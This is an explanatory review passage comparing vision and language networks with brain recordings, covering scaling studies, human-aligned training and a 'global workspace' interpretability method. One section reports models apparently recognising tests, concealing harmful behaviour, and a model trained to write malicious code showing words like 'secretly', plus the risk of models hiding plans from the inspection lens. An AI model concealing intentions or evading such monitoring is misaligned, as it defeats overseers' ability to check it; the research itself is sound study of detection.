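Most of the experiments so far changed one network and measured the result. Other researchers compare many existing networks to see whether the more capable ones are also more like brains. If they are, ordinary progress already makes networks more brain-like, and a developer would gain little by trying to add that similarity. If they aren't, making a capable network more brain-like might reduce its performance or restore something useful it had lost.

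### Vision networks and the visual cortex

For several years, better vision models seemed to be more like brains. In 2014 Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained only to name objects responded to pictures much as neurons in monkey inferior temporal cortex (IT) do. More accurate networks also predicted the neurons' responses better.

That relationship has since reversed. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) examined 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for brain similarity. On three sets of IT recordings, the networks that did best on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, had become worse at predicting the neurons. The researchers then tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found the same trade-off. One large network classified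 84.9% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 74.3% for a small one, but predicted the neurons no better. Adversarial training made no difference.

Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, though in many positions. The neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no face category. But the leaderboard recordings, which came from neurons that respond to objects in general, showed the same trade-off, so the choice of neurons probably doesn't explain it.

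*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. On the Brain-Score data, similarity to IT rose with accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then fell. In the larger collection, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3 (2019). Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data were more brain-like, but size, depth, training data and type of network all failed to explain the differences among the more accurate ones.

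### Enlarging networks under controlled conditions

Those networks came from many developers, who changed the size, data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of pictures separately. They measured neural similarity in four visual areas, from V1 to IT. They also measured behavioural similarity, which is high if a network confuses the same objects that primates confuse. Their fitted curves are

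$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Here C is training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, and a score of 1 would be a perfect match. The curves give these values:

| Training compute, in operations | Neural similarity | Behavioural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

Neural similarity never exceeds 0.48 on this curve, however much compute a developer adds, while behavioural similarity continues towards 1. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. They found the same pattern in networks trained without labels.

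Neural similarity levelled off in Gokce and Schrimpf's study but declined in the work by Linsley's group. The difference may come from the training data. Gokce and Schrimpf mostly used two standard image datasets, while many of the most accurate networks in the Linsley group's comparison had also learned from enormous datasets from the internet. Neither study supports the idea that making vision networks larger will by itself make them steadily more brain-like.

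Gokce and Schrimpf also tested CORnet-S, the network modelled on the stages of the primate visual system. It was more brain-like than the other networks when there were few training pictures, but the others caught up as the number of pictures grew, much as one would expect from the bitter lesson. Adding pictures helped more than enlarging the networks. According to the fitted curves, the best use of ten times the compute is about five times as many training examples and a network only twice as large.

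### Restoring what accurate networks lost

Networks and people can give the same answer for different reasons. A network might recognise a fish partly from the hands of the angler holding it, while a person looks at the fish. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, tested for this with data from an online game in which people had marked the most informative parts of nearly 200,000 ImageNet pictures. They compared the marked parts with the pixels that most affected each network's answer. A score of 100% would mean that a network agreed with people as closely as people agreed with one another.

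The best of 84 networks scored only 38% for human-likeness. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt, classified 85.8% of pictures correctly, but its human-likeness score was 22%, about the same as that of a network with 63% accuracy. Half of the networks did no better than a single average map, which mostly highlighted the centre of the picture.

In a second test, 199 people had about half a second to decide whether a partly hidden picture showed an animal. The more accurate networks used the visible parts in a less human-like way. Behavioural similarity rose, however, on Gokce and Schrimpf's measure of which objects a network confuses.

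Fel and colleagues then trained four networks with a "neural harmonizer", which adds a penalty for looking in the wrong places. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(\phi))^+ \right\|$$

The network's map is g and the human map is φ. P_i shrinks both to a coarser scale i, so they must match in outline as well as in detail. The function z rescales both maps to be comparable, with an average of zero, and the plus sign keeps only the areas of above-average importance.

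Suppose a picture of a bird has four parts: head, body, branch and sky. People give them importance scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, which become 1.73, 0, 0 and 0 after rescaling. A network that relies on the sky has a map of 0, 0, 0 and 1.73, so at this scale the penalty is about 2.4 before multiplying by λ. If the network learns to rely on the head instead, the penalty falls to zero.

The method worked best on a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes pictures much as a language model processes words. Its human-likeness rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its accuracy improved by 4%. If we count human-likeness as a safety gain, that is an alignment tax of about −4%. Two other networks also gained accuracy, and EfficientNetB0 gained very little. In the 2023 study, six harmonised networks predicted IT neurons better than any of the 135 ordinary ones, even though their training included no brain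 recordings.

So training could restore what accurate networks had lost without making them less accurate. Restoring it may also make them safer, because a network that depends on watermarks or backgrounds can fail when these change. Linsley and colleagues also report that harmonised networks respond to adversarial attacks more like people do.

It is less certain how much of the gain in accuracy came from the human maps. Fel and colleagues checked that VGG16 and ResNet50 reached only their published accuracy when trained the same way without the maps. That is a good matched baseline for those two networks, but the largest gain was in the ViT. In the online game, people marked pictures so that an artificial network could name the object, so the maps may partly record what helps a network rather than how people see. Training with maps from the wrong pictures would help separate these explanations.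 Fel and colleagues also didn't apply the method to the largest vision models, where much more training data might make human maps less useful.

### Language models and the language network

Studies comparing language models with the brain usually focus on the language network, a group of areas mainly in the left half of the brain that respond much more strongly to sentences than to lists of meaningless words. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 models with 77 million to 33 billion parameters. Eight were ordinary models and 17 had undergone instruction tuning, which is training on examples of requests and suitable responses.

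Instruction tuning raised brain similarity by 6.2% on average across three sets of brain scans. This is the reverse of brain-tuning, because a common method for making models more useful also made them slightly more brain-like. To find out why, Aw and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same material but left the instructions out for one. Both copies became more brain-like, but the increase was larger in the copy trained with instructions, so the material and the practice at following instructions both seem to have contributed.

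People read surprising words more slowly, so the researchers also checked whether the words that slowed readers down were the ones each model predicted poorly. Instruction tuning generally didn't improve this match, even though it had increased the models' similarity to brains. That increase may not be reliable either. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Gao and colleagues that two of the same kinds of instruction-tuned model predicted brain activity during reading no better than the versions without instruction tuning.

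Aw and colleagues also found that larger models were much more brain-like, with a correlation of 0.95 between brain similarity and the logarithm of model size. Brain similarity had a correlation of 0.81 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On these figures, ordinary scaling would make language models more brain-like without help from neuroscience.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *From Language to Cognition*. They tested eight models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on the same text. Brain similarity rose early, as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while knowledge and reasoning kept improving. Once the models could predict the next word better than people can, further improvement in prediction was no longer associated with greater brain similarity. Model size didn't reliably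 predict brain similarity either when the researchers used the same number of units from every model.

### How the choice of score changes the answer

The number of units matters because larger models usually supply more numbers to the regression that predicts brain activity. With 4,000 numbers instead of 1,000, the regression has more chances to find a useful combination, even if the larger model doesn't represent language in a more human way. Aw and colleagues also gave each model the score of its best layer, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to choose from.

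The choice of test sentences can matter as much as the choice of model. In one dataset, people read short passages on 24 topics. If a passage's first sentence is in the training set and its second is in the test set, what the two have in common can inflate the regression's score. When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the training set, the raw scores of trained models fell by half. Models with random weights still scored about half as well as trained ones on this stricter test, so a sizeable part of the score comes from how a network combines words before any training.

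A different score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), measures how closely the similarities between sentences in the model match those in the brain. CKA gave about the same result whether the model received real sentences or random strings of words, and it ranked untrained models above trained ones. Aw and colleagues had reported that their trends also held under CKA, but that is weak support if the score can't distinguish sentences from random words.

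An average over the brain can also hide changes. Sourati and colleagues made six specialised versions of each of three language models, for subjects such as numbers, space and social life, once by fine-tuning the models and once by changing only the prompt. Across three sets of scans, each version tended to match the brain areas for its own subject better than the other versions did. The effect appeared in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and was statistically significant in 12, but the overall score hardly changed.

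Brain similarity may also depend on how complex a model's representations are. *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino, 2026) used existing brain recordings of seven people in conversation. It estimated how many independent dimensions each layer of three language models used to represent what the speakers said. When the models received at least a few seconds of earlier dialogue, layers with more dimensions matched the brain much better. The extra dimensions could give the regression more features for predicting brain activity, whether or not the brain represents dialogue in a similar way.

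Even a perfect score would leave the cause of these trends uncertain. Aw and colleagues' largest models came from a different family than their smallest ones and had learned from different data, so size, knowledge and training text changed together. A correlation of 0.95 can't show which of these made the models more brain-like, or that brain similarity made them more capable. Testing whether brain similarity improves capability requires experiments that change one model, for example by harmonising a vision network or training a language model to predict brain scans badly, while controlling for everything else the training changes.

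### A workspace that nobody designed

Researchers can also compare a model with a theory of the brain instead of with recordings. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes work in parallel outside our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where other processes can use it and we can report it in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for a similar workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, whose transformer design does not include one.

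They began by looking for concepts that a model was ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change in the model's internal activity, h, would affect its final layer at the same or a later position in the text:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers a thousand texts because a single text would mix the model's general readiness to mention a concept with what it was about to write. The researchers multiply the current activity by J and apply the model's usual step for choosing words, which produces a ranked list of words. They call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. In one test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the copied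 sentence.

These representations usually made up less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, but they had a disproportionate effect on what it reported. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, then replaced the representation of its choice with that of another sport. Swapping only the part the lens could read put the new answer among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. When the researchers suppressed the readable part, the model still wrote fluently but performed poorly on complex reasoning.

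Gurnee and colleagues also found structural signs of a workspace. The readable representations served this function only in the middle layers, and only about 25 of them were strongly active at once. They had broader connections to the rest of the network than other representations. Larger models were better at keeping a concept active when instructed to. This suggests some brain-like organisation may develop as models grow, in which case adding a workspace by hand could be redundant.

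The resemblance is incomplete because a transformer has no clearly separate input processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of circulating as it does in the brain. It is also unclear whether concepts compete for entry to the workspace as sharply as the theory says they do in people. Not all neuroscientists accept the theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired the research. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they discussed the work with the team while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

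For safety, the more useful result is that supervisors can read some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Unwritten reasoning was the difficulty with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output didn't mention them. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" when a model seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Removing those representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had concealed. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

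The theory also suggested a new training method. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing words such as "honest" and "integrity" from its workspace undid most of the improvement. This is a promising example of neuroscience guiding safety work, but it isn't evidence of a negative alignment tax because the reported gain is in behaviour, not capability.

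The lens has limits as an inspection tool. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and it gives little readable information in roughly the first third of the layers. A harmful habit that needed no deliberate reasoning might also operate outside the workspace. If developers trained models to keep suspicious words out of the lens's output, the models might learn to represent the same plans in another form.

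### Why similar representations can serve different goals

A brain-like representation is weak evidence of what a system will use it for. Most of these comparisons involve brain areas that handle vision and language, not motivation. People with damage confined to their language areas can lose language and still reason about what others believe. A model could therefore match the language network perfectly without matching the areas people use to understand one another, let alone those that produce social drives.

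The usual scores also leave out much of what makes one person kinder than another. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare how well a model predicts a person's brain activity with how well other people's brain activity predicts it. If a generous person and a swindler follow the same story, this standard includes the activity they share but excludes most of what differs between them, so a model can get a full score by representing what both understood.

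In Sourati and colleagues' experiment, a prompt telling a model to concentrate on social life made its activity more like that of the brain's social areas, without changing its weights. Someone could give the same prompt to a model that counsels grieving people or to one that writes fraudulent appeals for money. To tell the two apart, a supervisor would need to examine what each model was planning and what it did.
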